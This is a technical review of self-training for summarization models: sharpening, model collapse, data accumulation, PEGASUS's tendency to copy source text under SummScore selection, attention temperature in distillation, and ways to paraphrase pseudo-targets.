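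The model itself can also select which of its outputs to train on. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how this could improve a model, since training on its own outputs cannot add information it does not already have. They propose that a model may be better at recognizing a good response than at generating one. For instance, calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible responses can be extremely hard. They call training that shifts a model towards the responses it rates highest "sharpening".

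The simplest version uses the model's own probability as the score. For each prompt, the researchers sample $N$ responses, keep the one with the highest probability and train the model on it. Training is successful if, on nearly all prompts, the model gives most of its probability to the response $y^\star(x)$ that the base model rated as most probable for prompt $x$. This can work only if that response turns up among the samples, and Huang and colleagues measure how hard it is to find with a coverage coefficient:

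$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p_{\mathrm{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

If the most probable response has a probability of 0.25 on every prompt, the coefficient is 4, and ten samples miss that response only about 6% of the time. If its probability is 0.001, the coefficient is 1,000, and even a thousand samples miss it 37% of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that sharpening succeeds with enough prompts and a number of samples per prompt proportional to the coefficient. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this dependence if it can only sample from the base model and look up the samples' probabilities. Reinforcement learning can sometimes get around the limit by deliberately exploring unusual responses, but only under extra assumptions about the model. The results for the simple version assume that the retrained model can represent the distribution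 of the selected responses. They guarantee only that the model will concentrate on its most probable response, and whether that response is good has to be tested empirically.

For math and logic problems, a model's more probable responses are often more likely to be correct. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from several language models, and correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones for every combination of model and task they tested. They then trained two models, each on its own most probable responses, and compared them with the original models using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Relative to the original model, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by about 19% on MATH, a set of difficult math problems, by 12% on logic puzzles and by 2% on elementary math problems. Mistral-7B's rose by about 9% on MATH, though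 with a large margin of error. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose combinations that had looked promising without training and reported the best point during each training run.

Picking the most probable response sometimes made accuracy worse. In some cases the model was poor at the task, so its probabilities didn't reliably indicate which responses were correct. In others, the method favored short responses because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. On elementary math problems, GPT-3.5's most probable responses were often too short to include the reasoning it needed.

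A math problem usually has one right answer, so concentrating on it does little harm, although the model may lose other ways of reaching it, which affects pass@k (the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds). A news article has many good summaries, and sharpening a summarization model would concentrate its probability on one wording for each article even if hundreds of others were just as good. That wording need not be a copy, even if the model usually copies. For example, if copied summaries have a total probability of 0.60 split equally among 20 texts, each has a probability of only 0.03, so sharpening would favor a single light edit with a probability of 0.05.

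### Losing rare outputs by chance

Even without selection, a model retrained on its own outputs gradually loses rare ones, because a finite sample can miss them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this decline "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They identify finite samples as the primary cause. Imperfect training methods and models that cannot represent the true distribution can make it worse. Early on, the model loses information about unlikely outputs. Later, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and usually vary much less.

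Suppose an output has a probability of 1 in 50,000 and the next training set contains 50,000 independent samples. There is about a 37% chance that the output does not appear in the set. If the next model fits those samples exactly, it gives the missing output a probability of zero, and no later model that trains only on its predecessor's outputs can bring it back. An output that does appear may come up more often than expected, so the average share stays the same even as individual outputs disappear.

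Shumailov and colleagues show that if this continues forever, a model with a fixed list of possible outputs ends up producing only one of them. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. In the three-type example, random sampling would eventually leave only copies in 60% of runs, only light edits in 30% and only free rewrites in 10%, whereas selection pushes every run in the same direction.

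It may take a very long time, however. Suresh and colleagues prove that if a word occurs $\lambda$ times in the original data, the probability that it still occurs after $k$ rounds is at least

$$1-e^{-\lambda/k}.$$

A word that occurs ten times has at least a 96% chance of surviving three rounds and a 63% chance of surviving ten. The number of rounds before a word is lost grows roughly in proportion to its initial count. The proof covers models that treat words as independent draws, but the result also matched Suresh and colleagues' experiments with models that take a few preceding words into account. They conclude that frequent words and phrases might survive very many rounds if language models fit their training data almost exactly.

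Selection eliminates outputs much faster than random sampling does. With 50,000 documents and the selector that keeps the more copied summary, free rewrites would fall from about 5,000 before selection to 500 after one round, 5 after two, and most likely none after three. Random sampling alone would almost never eliminate 5,000 free rewrites in three rounds. In practice, selection makes some outputs rare, and chance removes the last of them.

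In the best-known experiment with language models, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model, on Wikipedia articles and then trained each new version on text from the previous one. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. It started at 34 and rose by roughly 20 to 28 points over the generations when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they kept 10% of it. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Their theory emphasizes finite samples as the cause, but the experiment does not separate this from the effect of decoding. They generated the text with beam search, so some of the narrowing may be due to that.

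*Break Step* (2026) identifies reused random numbers as another possible cause of narrowing. Theories of collapse assume that each generation consists of fresh random draws, but software for running language models may reuse the same random numbers in every generation. In the paper's experiments, this reuse made seven of eight models quickly lose variety in their wording. With new random numbers in each generation, all seven kept their variety, although five of the eight models still drifted slowly. Fast narrowing in a self-training experiment is therefore not always evidence of selection or of a basic limit on learning from synthetic text.

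### Replacing or accumulating data

Most experiments that produced collapse discarded the old data in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the original data and adding each new batch of synthetic data to it. They trained small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When new data replaced the old, the models' error on real stories rose with each round, and faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the data accumulated, the error stayed the same or fell. The larger size of the accumulated dataset doesn't fully explain this, because models trained on a purely synthetic dataset of the same size still got worse, though more slowly.

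They explain the difference with a theorem about linear regression, where a model predicts a number from $d$ input features. Each round adds $T$ examples whose labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ rounds, the error is

$$\text{replacing: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n,\qquad \text{accumulating: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}.$$

Replacing the data adds the full noise of every round to the error. With accumulation, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it is added, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks to $1/i^2$. These contributions add up to no more than $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the initial error. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times its initial value with replacement but only 1.55 times with accumulation. The theorem assumes independent, normally distributed input features and more examples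 than features, so it helps explain the language models' behavior but does not prove that they must behave this way.

Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of "model collapse", disputes such broad claims and stresses the difference between replacing and accumulating data. They disagree partly because researchers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares the model's error with that of a model trained only on real data. An error that levels off at 1.64 times its original value is not collapse by the first standard but is a substantial loss by the second.

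Training on everything ever generated takes more and more compute, which a limited computing budget may not allow. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) reports that Kazdan and colleagues earlier found a slow decline when each generation trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. Sampling this way is better than replacing the old data each generation, but it does not prevent the decline.

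Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not study selection, and they list human filtering of the outputs as a question for future work. Ferbach and colleagues study selection with a training set that contains $\lambda$ selected outputs for every output from a fixed reference source, such as real data. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $1/(K-1)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution and the reference distribution never exceeds $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$, however many rounds follow. The average of $e^{r}$ still ends up higher than in the reference data. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with one selected image for every two real ones, the classes stayed roughly equal in size while the average score rose and then leveled off.

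The condition becomes stricter as the number of candidates, $K$, grows, because selected outputs must make up less than $1/K$ of the training set. If the selector chooses from 20 candidates, that means under 5%. A little real data also does not protect against every kind of selection. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers who deliberately chose misleading images still distorted the model.

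Ravaut and colleagues had no human-written summaries to mix in, but the theorem also holds when the reference source is the base model. If two thirds of the training set in the three-type example are unselected summaries from the base model, and one third come from the selector that keeps whichever of two summaries copies more, copying levels off at about 70% instead of approaching 100%, and free rewrites keep a share of about 7%. Mixing in these unselected summaries would help a model that starts with some variety, but it would do little for PEGASUS, which had almost none.

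## Why summarization models drift toward copying the source

Selection can only strengthen tendencies a model already has, so the drift toward copying starts with how the model learned to copy. PEGASUS learned to copy during pre-training. Selectors that reward similarity to the source can then reinforce the tendency, and so can the way a model spreads its attention over the article while generating a summary.

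### Pre-training on missing sentences

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, wanted to train a summarization model on hundreds of millions of web pages and news articles that had no human-written summaries. They therefore took the training targets from the documents themselves. Their method removes several important sentences from a document, puts a marker in each gap, and trains the model to generate the missing sentences as one continuous text. To find the important sentences, they score each sentence $x_i$ of a document $D$ by its word overlap with everything else in the document:

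$$s_i=\text{ROUGE-1}\,(x_i,\;D\setminus\{x_i\}).$$

The highest-scoring sentences become the target. In an article about a bridge closure, "The council closed the old bridge on Monday" would probably score well, because the rest of the article keeps mentioning the council and the bridge. The model then has to reconstruct that sentence from the others.

A model cannot copy a sentence that is missing from its input. Zhang and colleagues rejected the simpler option of leaving the selected sentences in place because the model would learn only to copy. In the final version, however, they left 20% of the selected sentences in the input "to encourage the model to copy", since the human-written summaries in some datasets stay close to the source. They selected 45% of each document's sentences, so about 9% of the document's sentences appeared in both the input and the target.

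When PEGASUS summarizes an article without further training, the input contains every important sentence. Pre-training has rewarded the model for generating such sentences in the document's own words, and copying them is the obvious way to do that. Ravaut and colleagues also suggest that the pre-training targets may explain the copying. Neither paper measures how much PEGASUS would copy if its developers had removed all the selected sentences from the pre-training inputs.

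Fine-tuning can reduce this copying. On XSum, where the human-written summaries reword the source heavily, PEGASUS scored 3.00 on ROUGE-2 without fine-tuning and 24.56 after fine-tuning on those summaries. A model that only copies could hardly reach 24.56. PEGASUS starts out copying because of its pre-training, and self-training keeps it copying because the new targets come from the same model.

### A selector that compares summaries with the source

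Ravaut and colleagues call their selector SummScore. Its weighted sum for a candidate summary $C$ is

$$S(C)=\sum_{j=1}^{8}\theta_j F_j(C),\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{8}\theta_j=1.$$

Six features compare the candidate with the source document. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BLEU count shared words and phrases. BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT use language models to estimate how similar their meanings are. The other two features measure the candidate alone. One averages the shares of its words, bigrams and trigrams that are not repeats. The other is one divided by the difference between its length and the average summary length, capped at 1.

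None of the eight features rewards wording that is absent from the source. The diversity feature comes closest, but it only penalizes repetition within a summary, so three different copied sentences can get the highest score. Ravaut and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap features "might encourage too much copying", which is one reason they added the measures of meaning. Those measures can give a good paraphrase a high score, but they can also give one to a copied sentence, since it has the same meaning as the original.

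The weights $\theta$ depend on the source as well. Without human-written summaries to tune against, Ravaut and colleagues used sentences from the document as a stand-in summary, $\tilde{y}_i$. They tried three random sentences, the first three sentences, and the 30% of sentences that overlap most with the rest of the document, which is nearly the rule that PEGASUS's developers used. They then searched for the weights whose chosen candidates had the highest mean ROUGE against the stand-in:

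$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_i \text{mean ROUGE}\big(\tilde{y}_i,\ \mathrm{SummScore}_\theta(C_i)\big).$$

When a document's first three sentences stand in for the reference summary, a candidate that copies them exactly gets a perfect score, while a paraphrase loses points. The search used 1,000 documents (fewer for the smallest dataset) and random changes to the weights, with at most 1,000 attempts per search.

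The resulting weights for PEGASUS vary a great deal between datasets. WikiHow consists of how-to articles and SAMSum of chat conversations.

| Feature (weight in %) | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum | WikiHow | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 with source | 0 | 5.0 | 87.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 with source | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU with source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BERTScore with source | 42.8 | 78.4 | 8.3 | 77.5 |
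| BARTScore with source | 33.8 | 14.3 | 0 | 22.5 |
| BLEURT with source | 13.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Little repetition | 5.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Typical length | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In SummScore, similarity to the source accounts for at least 92% of the weight on every dataset. On WikiHow, nearly all of that weight is on plain word overlap, and SummScore picked the longest of the 20 candidates 64% of the time, compared with 5% for a random choice. A longer summary can share more words with a long document, so this kind of selector can reinforce length as well as copying.

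It is less clear how much SummScore adds to PEGASUS's copying. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, its first selection slightly raised the share of new bigrams, from 0.89% to 0.94%. This is probably because nearly all the candidates were copies that differed mainly in which sentences they copied, so SummScore had few rewrites to reject.

Ravaut and colleagues also used SummScore to select from 20 candidate summaries per article by ChatGPT, which rewords much more. Compared with ChatGPT's first candidate, the selected summaries' mean ROUGE was 4% higher on CNN and Daily Mail but 10% lower on XSum. They suspect that sentences from XSum articles are too unlike the human-written summaries to serve as stand-ins. A selector that favors the source's wording would produce this pattern, since it would raise ROUGE only where human summaries stay fairly close to the article. The evidence is indirect, though,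 because Ravaut and colleagues report no novelty figures for ChatGPT.

### Sharp attention in the teacher

Models trained on human-written summaries also copy more than people do. *Attention Temperature Matters in Abstractive Summarization Distillation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied this in BART, a language model, after fine-tuning it on such summaries. BART then acted as a teacher, generating a summary for every training article, and smaller, faster student models trained on the results. This is distillation rather than strict self-training, because the student is a different model from the teacher and the articles already have human-written summaries, which the teacher learned from. But the students train on pseudo-targets, and can pick up a copying habit from them in the same way.

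The teacher's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had what Zhang and colleagues call a copy bias. About 56% of their four-word sequences came from the article, compared with 15% in human-written summaries. The teacher's summaries also had a leading bias, meaning they drew more on the early part of the article. When the researchers matched each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the article, 74% of the matches fell in the first 40%, compared with 64% for human writers.

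Zhang and colleagues trace both biases to attention, the mechanism that weights each input word when a model produces the next output word. In their example article, the teacher's attention moved along the text one word at a time as it generated the summary, which is the pattern copying would produce. Most of the strong attention fell on the first 200 words.

The formula for attention is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\tau}\right)V.$$

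$QK^T$ contains a relevance score for each input word, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. $V$ holds the information that the model then averages using those weights. The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. It is normally $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in one attention unit, or 64 in BART. Zhang and colleagues raised it to

$$\tau=\lambda\sqrt{d},\qquad \lambda>1.$$

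Suppose the next word in the article has a relevance score of 32 and nine other words have scores of 8. At the normal temperature of 8, the next word gets 69% of the attention. With $\lambda=2$, the temperature is 16 and its share falls to 33%. The model is still biased toward continuing the passage, but other parts of the article now have more influence on what it generates.

The researchers changed the temperature only while the teacher generated its summaries, and the students trained and ran at the normal temperature. Changing the student's temperature did not work, probably because a model can adapt to the change during training.

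They tested the method on about 287,000 training articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 204,000 from XSum and 38,000 from the *New York Times*. The table gives the results on CNN and Daily Mail for a student with half as many output layers as the teacher.

| CNN and Daily Mail | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: mean ROUGE | 35.9 | 36.2 | 35.6 | |
| Teacher: new bigrams (%) | 23.6 | 27.4 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
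| Student: mean ROUGE | 35.1 | 35.7 | 36.2 | |
| Student: new bigrams (%) | 15.2 | 16.6 | 21.4 | 58.5 |

With $\lambda=2$, the teacher's summaries scored slightly lower than usual but produced a better student, which outscored even the teacher at its normal temperature. The pseudo-targets with the highest ROUGE were therefore not the best for training. With $\lambda=3$, however, the student's mean ROUGE fell to 33.8.

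The student also copied more than the summaries it trained on. At the normal temperature, 23.6% of the bigrams in the teacher's summaries were new, but only 15.2% of those in the student's. The figures seem to come from different sets of articles, but the human-written summaries of those sets differ by less than three points on this measure. No selector was involved, so a model can evidently become more extractive just by training on another model's summaries and then generating its own with beam search, which favors likely wording. Zhang and colleagues trained only one generation of students, so they did not test whether the loss of new wording would compound.

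The gains were smaller on XSum, where the teacher already reworded heavily. With $\lambda=1.5$, the student's mean ROUGE rose from 34.3 to 34.8 and its share of new bigrams from 78.7% to 80.6%. On the *New York Times* articles, the student's ROUGE scores also improved, but its share of new bigrams rose only from 21.2% to 21.9% with $\lambda=2$. Reduced copying therefore can't explain most of the ROUGE improvement on those articles, which may have come from better coverage of their later parts.

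One student was the same size as the teacher, so its setup was the closest to self-training. On CNN and Daily Mail, it scored a mean ROUGE of 35.0 when trained on the teacher's ordinary summaries, below the teacher's 35.9. With $\lambda=2$ it reached 36.4.

Sharp attention is at least partly a cause of copying, since the teacher copied less when Zhang and colleagues changed the temperature directly. The attention that links the output to the article also mattered most for quality. When they returned only that part to its normal temperature, the ROUGE-1 score on validation articles fell from 45.65 to 44.45, while doing the same for the part that reads the article made no difference. They also cite earlier research in which models tended to copy when their next-word predictions were confident and to produce new bigrams when those predictions were less certain. These findings don't explain why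 BART's attention was so sharp to begin with. Imitation of the human-written summaries it was trained on does not fully explain its copying, because those summaries contained far less copied text.

### The case for copying

Copying is a safe way to avoid inventing facts, although a copied sentence can still mislead out of context, for instance if "he" seems to refer to someone else. Ravaut and colleagues expected SummScore to make summaries more accurate because it keeps them close to the source. Three raters compared SummScore's choices with PEGASUS's top beams on 50 news articles. On average, they found SummScore's choice more factually consistent for 19 articles and the top beam for 15, a small difference given how much the raters' counts varied.

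*BLooP* (2026) makes a stronger case with a more recent model. Its method pushes Llama, Meta's family of language models, toward word pairs from the source as it generates a summary. The summaries contained less new wording but were no less readable, and they were more faithful to the source by both human ratings and automatic measures. The remaining new wording was also slightly more likely to match the human-written summaries.

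Another reason news articles favor copying is that they put the important facts first. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, See and colleagues' baseline of copying the first three sentences scores about five ROUGE-1 points higher than PEGASUS without fine-tuning. PEGASUS could therefore raise its score just by learning to copy the opening of every article.

That advantage does not carry over to other kinds of text. Versions of PEGASUS pre-trained on the first sentences of documents, instead of the most important ones, did decently on news but much worse on how-to articles and Reddit stories. A higher ROUGE score also doesn't show that readers prefer a summary. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rank summaries of 50 news articles from best to worst and converted the ranks to a scale from 1 to 4. The student trained with $\lambda=2$ averaged 2.7, the ordinary student 2.1 and the human-written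 summaries 2.4. The raters may have liked the shorter length or better coverage as much as the rewording. They also judged faithfulness, but the paper reports only the overall ranking.

The better reply to the case for copying is that it supports copying only as an option. *BLooP* changes how Llama generates text without changing its weights, so a user can increase copying for a legal document and reduce it for a news digest. Self-training changes the weights, so the user loses that choice once the model almost never produces free rewrites.

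### How much current models copy

PEGASUS and BART are now mainly of historical interest, and recent language models copy much less. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, asked five openly available models for very short summaries of about 35,600 biomedical abstracts. They compared the results with summaries researchers had written for annotated bibliographies, which were usually one sentence long.

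| Summaries by | New words (%) | New bigrams (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 35.4 | 77.1 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5 | 73.8 | 60 |
| gpt-oss | 39.2 | 80.9 | 62 |
| Llama 4 | 39.9 | 81.6 | 43 |
| Qwen3 | 37.7 | 80.7 | 153 |
| Human researchers | 46.1 | 86.3 | 25 |

All five models stayed closer to the source's wording than the researchers did, by 5 to 13 percentage points for bigrams. Less than 1% of PEGASUS's bigrams on XSum were new, although the human-written summaries there are also one sentence long and nearly as abstractive as the researchers'. The comparison between the models is less precise because most of them did not keep to the requested length, some produced long, repetitive texts, and Lyu and Ke switched off the step-by-step reasoning of three models to save time.

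A model that rewords this much could lose more of its rewording through self-training than PEGASUS could. It also produces a wider range of outputs to select from, so the selector has a larger effect, whether it favors copying or rewording.

In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) trained BART, a small model, on summaries that large language models had generated for 1,000 news articles. BART still copied more than the large models and human writers did, but the gap was narrower when the summaries came from nine different models. This is also distillation, and the result fits the earlier finding that students copy more than their teachers.

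Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025) test a method closer to self-training in *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on human-written news summaries and had it summarize Wikipedia articles. They then trained new copies of mT5 on both sets of summaries. In two languages for which they report average novelty, the self-trained models scored 5.2 and 5.6, compared with 9.2 and 12.7 for models trained only on human-written summaries. The human-written summaries scored 63.9 and 50.5. Copying increased even though the training data still included human-written summaries and no selector favored summaries close to the source.

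Self-training did not reliably improve quality enough to make up for this. It raised ROUGE scores when each model covered a single language with little data, but in models that covered many languages, the scores stayed the same or fell. mT5 also copied heavily before self-training and is far smaller than the models Lyu and Ke tested, so these results don't show how quickly a current large model would drift toward copying, or whether it would at all.

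## How pseudo-targets are paraphrased without human labels

A paraphraser can add variety that selection cannot, because it rewrites a pseudo-target in words that PEGASUS would hardly ever have chosen. Training one on pairs of sentences that people have written or checked to mean the same thing would require the kind of work that self-training is meant to avoid, so Ravaut and colleagues made their training pairs from the unlabelled documents. Other researchers have paraphrased with machine translation or a general-purpose language model, neither of which needs new labels for the task.

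### Training pairs from the document itself

The approach comes from FAR-RW, a summarization method that Zhihao Zhang and three colleagues describe in *Unsupervised abstractive summarization via sentence rewriting* (2023). FAR-RW extracts important sentences from a document and has BART rewrite them. Its purpose was fluency, because sentences lifted from different parts of an article often read badly one after another. The rewriting model learned from sentence pairs that the researchers sampled automatically, with no manual annotation. Ravaut and colleagues used the same idea to make pseudo-targets less extractive and more varied. Their procedure for each dataset has six steps:

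1. In every document, find the *n* most salient sentences, meaning those that overlap most with the rest of the document. These are the input.
2. Find the *n* sentences with the highest mean ROUGE against that input. These are the target. (They have to come from the rest of the document, since every sentence is its own best match.)
3. Fine-tune BART-large to generate the target from the input.
4. Have PEGASUS generate candidate summaries for the training documents, and let SummScore select a pseudo-target for each.
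5. Run the *x*% most extractive pseudo-targets through the paraphraser and leave the others as they are.
6. Train PEGASUS on the resulting mixture.

Another round would start from step 4. The number *n* matches each dataset's usual summary length, which is three sentences for CNN and Daily Mail, one for XSum, and two for WikiHow and SAMSum. BART trains for five passes through the pairs. When it paraphrases, it uses beam search with five beams and cannot repeat any sequence of three words.

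The share *x* is 100% on XSum but much lower elsewhere, because paraphrasing can make a pseudo-target worse. Ravaut and colleagues picked the shares that best balanced ROUGE and abstractiveness, and their figures for this balance come from test articles with human-written summaries. This part of the method is therefore not entirely free of human labels, and a developer without such summaries would have to guess how much to paraphrase.

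### How much the wording changes

The paraphraser clearly changed the training targets, though the amount of change varied between datasets. In the table, "new" means absent from the original pseudo-target, not from the article.

| | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum | WikiHow | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per block | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pseudo-targets paraphrased (%) | 25 | 100 | 50 | 12.5 |
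| Mean ROUGE with the original | 55.80 | 62.13 | 81.26 | 50.64 |
| New words (%) | 17.28 | 20.93 | 7.96 | 22.52 |
| New bigrams (%) | 34.58 | 34.60 | 20.14 | 41.29 |

Paraphrasing changed the how-to articles in WikiHow least. Their mean ROUGE was 81, so most of the text stayed the same, and Ravaut and colleagues say the paraphraser seemed to struggle with them.

The paraphraser seems to have learned to introduce new wording, although training on pairs from the same document could have taught it only to swap in phrases from elsewhere in that document, leaving the summary as extractive as before. When Ravaut and colleagues paraphrased all the selected summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail test articles, 35.18% of the bigrams in the paraphrases did not appear in the article. The figure was 30.30% on XSum, 17.13% on WikiHow and 37.45% on SAMSum. These shares are close to those in the table, although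 the table covers training documents.

On XSum, about 21% of the individual words in a paraphrase are absent from the original pseudo-target, and about 13% are absent from both the pseudo-target and the article. The paraphraser therefore seems to have taken more than a third of its new words from the article and put them into new combinations. The remaining 13% could be synonyms or invented details, which a word count cannot distinguish.

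### Whether the pairs are paraphrases

Two sentences from one article can share many words and still state different facts. Suppose the salient sentence is "The council closed the old bridge on Monday". Another sentence in the article, "Officials have barred all traffic from the crossing since Monday", would be a fair paraphrase, but its ROUGE-1 score is 22.2 because it shares only "the" and "Monday" with the salient sentence. A third sentence, "The council had closed the old bridge on two earlier occasions", is about different events but scores 73.7, so the matching rule would choose it.

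The rule also works against the goal of finding paraphrases, because it selects the sentence whose wording overlaps most with the input. The more thoroughly a sentence rewords the input, the less likely it is to become the target. High-scoring pairs are mostly near-repetitions or sentences about the same people and things that add other facts. The second kind is probably common because news articles seldom repeat a fact in full.

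Such pairs could train BART to invent details. Its input contains only the article's salient sentences, which don't mention the earlier closures, but it is still trained to include those closures in its output.

The available scores suggest that BART did not learn this very well. On validation documents, the mean ROUGE between its output and the target sentences was only 15.58 on XSum, 17.44 on SAMSum, 20.34 on WikiHow and 32.88 on CNN/Daily Mail. Its rewrites of pseudo-targets stayed much closer to their input, as the table shows. A likely explanation is that BART often could not predict the target and instead reused the wording of its input, which overlaps with the target by design. If so, the paraphraser preserves meaning better than its training pairs do because it only partly learned to imitate them.

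The method clearly produces new wording, but whether that wording keeps the original meaning is an open question. The low scores do not show that the meaning changed, because true paraphrases would also score low if BART could not guess their wording. Ravaut and colleagues describe the rewrites as not deviating too much from the originals, but their evidence is ROUGE, which does not measure meaning.

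### Back-translation

A translation system can paraphrase a text by translating it into another language, called the pivot, and then back, which is known as back-translation. Most such systems learned from translated texts, but they need no further examples for the task at hand. *Handling Anomalies of Synthetic Questions in Unsupervised Question Answering* (Hong, Kang and colleagues, 2020) used back-translation to reduce copying.

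The question-answering model was trained on questions that an earlier method had generated automatically. That method takes a sentence, removes a name or noun phrase to serve as the answer, and has a translation model turn the rest into a question. The translation model had learned largely by reproducing its own input, so it copied the sentence's wording. A sentence about a company that "began manufacturing its first street legal GT car in 1989" became a question beginning "How much does manufacturing its street legal GT car in 1989". The overlap between a generated question and the sentence containing its answer averaged 23.35 BLEU, compared with 3.02 for questions written by people. A question-answering model trained on such questions can learn to rely on matching words, and it fails when a real question is worded differently from the text.

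Hong and colleagues used Google Translate to back-translate 10,000 generated questions through each of nine pivot languages, then measured the BLEU score between each result and its original. A lower score means more of the wording has changed.

| Pivot language | BLEU with the original | Share of questions in the final mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 41.40 | 2.1 |
| Italian | 40.99 | 2.1 |
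| German | 37.02 | 2.7 |
| French | 35.36 | 3.0 |
| Spanish | 34.99 | 3.1 |
| Russian | 28.80 | 5.1 |
| Arabic | 25.32 | 7.7 |
| Hindi | 21.13 | 14.5 |
| Chinese | 15.59 | 59.6 |

The choice of pivot therefore controls how far the paraphrase moves from the original, at least on average. For their final dataset, the researchers picked a pivot at random for each question and favored the distant languages. The probability of language $t$ was

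$$P(t)=\frac{e^{\,1/(T\cdot \mathrm{BLEU}_t)}}{\sum_i e^{\,1/(T\cdot \mathrm{BLEU}_i)}},$$

with $T=1.2$ and BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. The numerator is about 210 for Chinese and 7.5 for Portuguese, which makes Chinese 28 times as likely.

With this mixture, overlap with the answer sentence fell from 23.35 to 7.76. The question-answering model also improved on SQuAD, a standard collection of questions written by people. Its F1 score, which measures the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, was 47.8 after training on 10,000 of the original questions. The score was 51.8 with Portuguese as the pivot, 53.0 with Chinese and 53.6 with the mixture, so even the mildest rewording, through Portuguese, produced most of the gain.

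This is good evidence that paraphrasing synthetic training data can counteract copying, but the copying was in the questions, which are the model's input. In summarization, the copying is in the text the model learns to generate, so an error in a paraphrase harms the model more directly.

A low BLEU score can also mean a bad translation. English and Chinese differ greatly in structure, which forces rewording but also gives the system more chances to lose meaning. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), a paper on Hausa and Fongbe, warns that for languages with little training data, poor translations can put errors into the back-translated text. The most distant pivot language is therefore not necessarily the best.

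### Prompting a language model

Since about 2023, the simplest option has been to ask a large language model for a paraphrase. In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) compared this with back-translation on Reddit comments labelled with emotions. They wanted more training examples of rare emotions such as grief, which had only 75.

They measured changes in wording by Jaccard dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the fraction of the two texts' distinct words that appear in both. To measure similarity in meaning, they used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The table gives averages. The prompted models wrote one paraphrase at a time, and each back-translation method used ten pivot languages.

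| Method | Change in wording | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Prompted GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Back-translation, DeepL | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Back-translation, GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Back-translation, MarianMT | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4-turbo | 0.96 | 0.15 |

Prompting changed more words and kept less of the meaning than back-translation with DeepL or GPT-4. GPT-4's paraphrases were longer than the originals, averaging 14 words compared with 12, whereas DeepL left the length unchanged. Extra words matter in a summary because they may add claims.

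The bottom two rows of the table show again that changing many words does not guarantee a good text. Back-translation with GPT-4-turbo changed nearly every word, but the results had little to do with the originals (similarity 0.15). They averaged 21 words, compared with 13 for the originals. Something probably went wrong in the procedure, since the closely related GPT-4 did well.

A prompt can also specify what must stay the same. Dal Bianco, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for three paraphrases of each training sentence and told it to preserve tense, register and factual content. In their German weather forecast data, "low-pressure areas determine our weather" became "our weather is determined by low-pressure areas" (in English translation). They then trained the translation model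 on all the versions, each paired with the same video of a signer.

The effect on BLEU depended on the data. The score rose from 9.56 to 10.33 on the weather forecasts. On a Greek dataset with only 331 different sentences, it fell from 94.38 to 92.22, because the model had learned alternative phrasings that did not match the single reference translation. On a very varied Argentinian dataset, it stayed at about 1.2.

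After training on the paraphrases, Dal Bianco and colleagues trained the model once more on the original sentences to restore the references' style. Summarization without human labels has no equivalent of this step, because the originals are the copied pseudo-targets and a final pass over them would bring the copying back.

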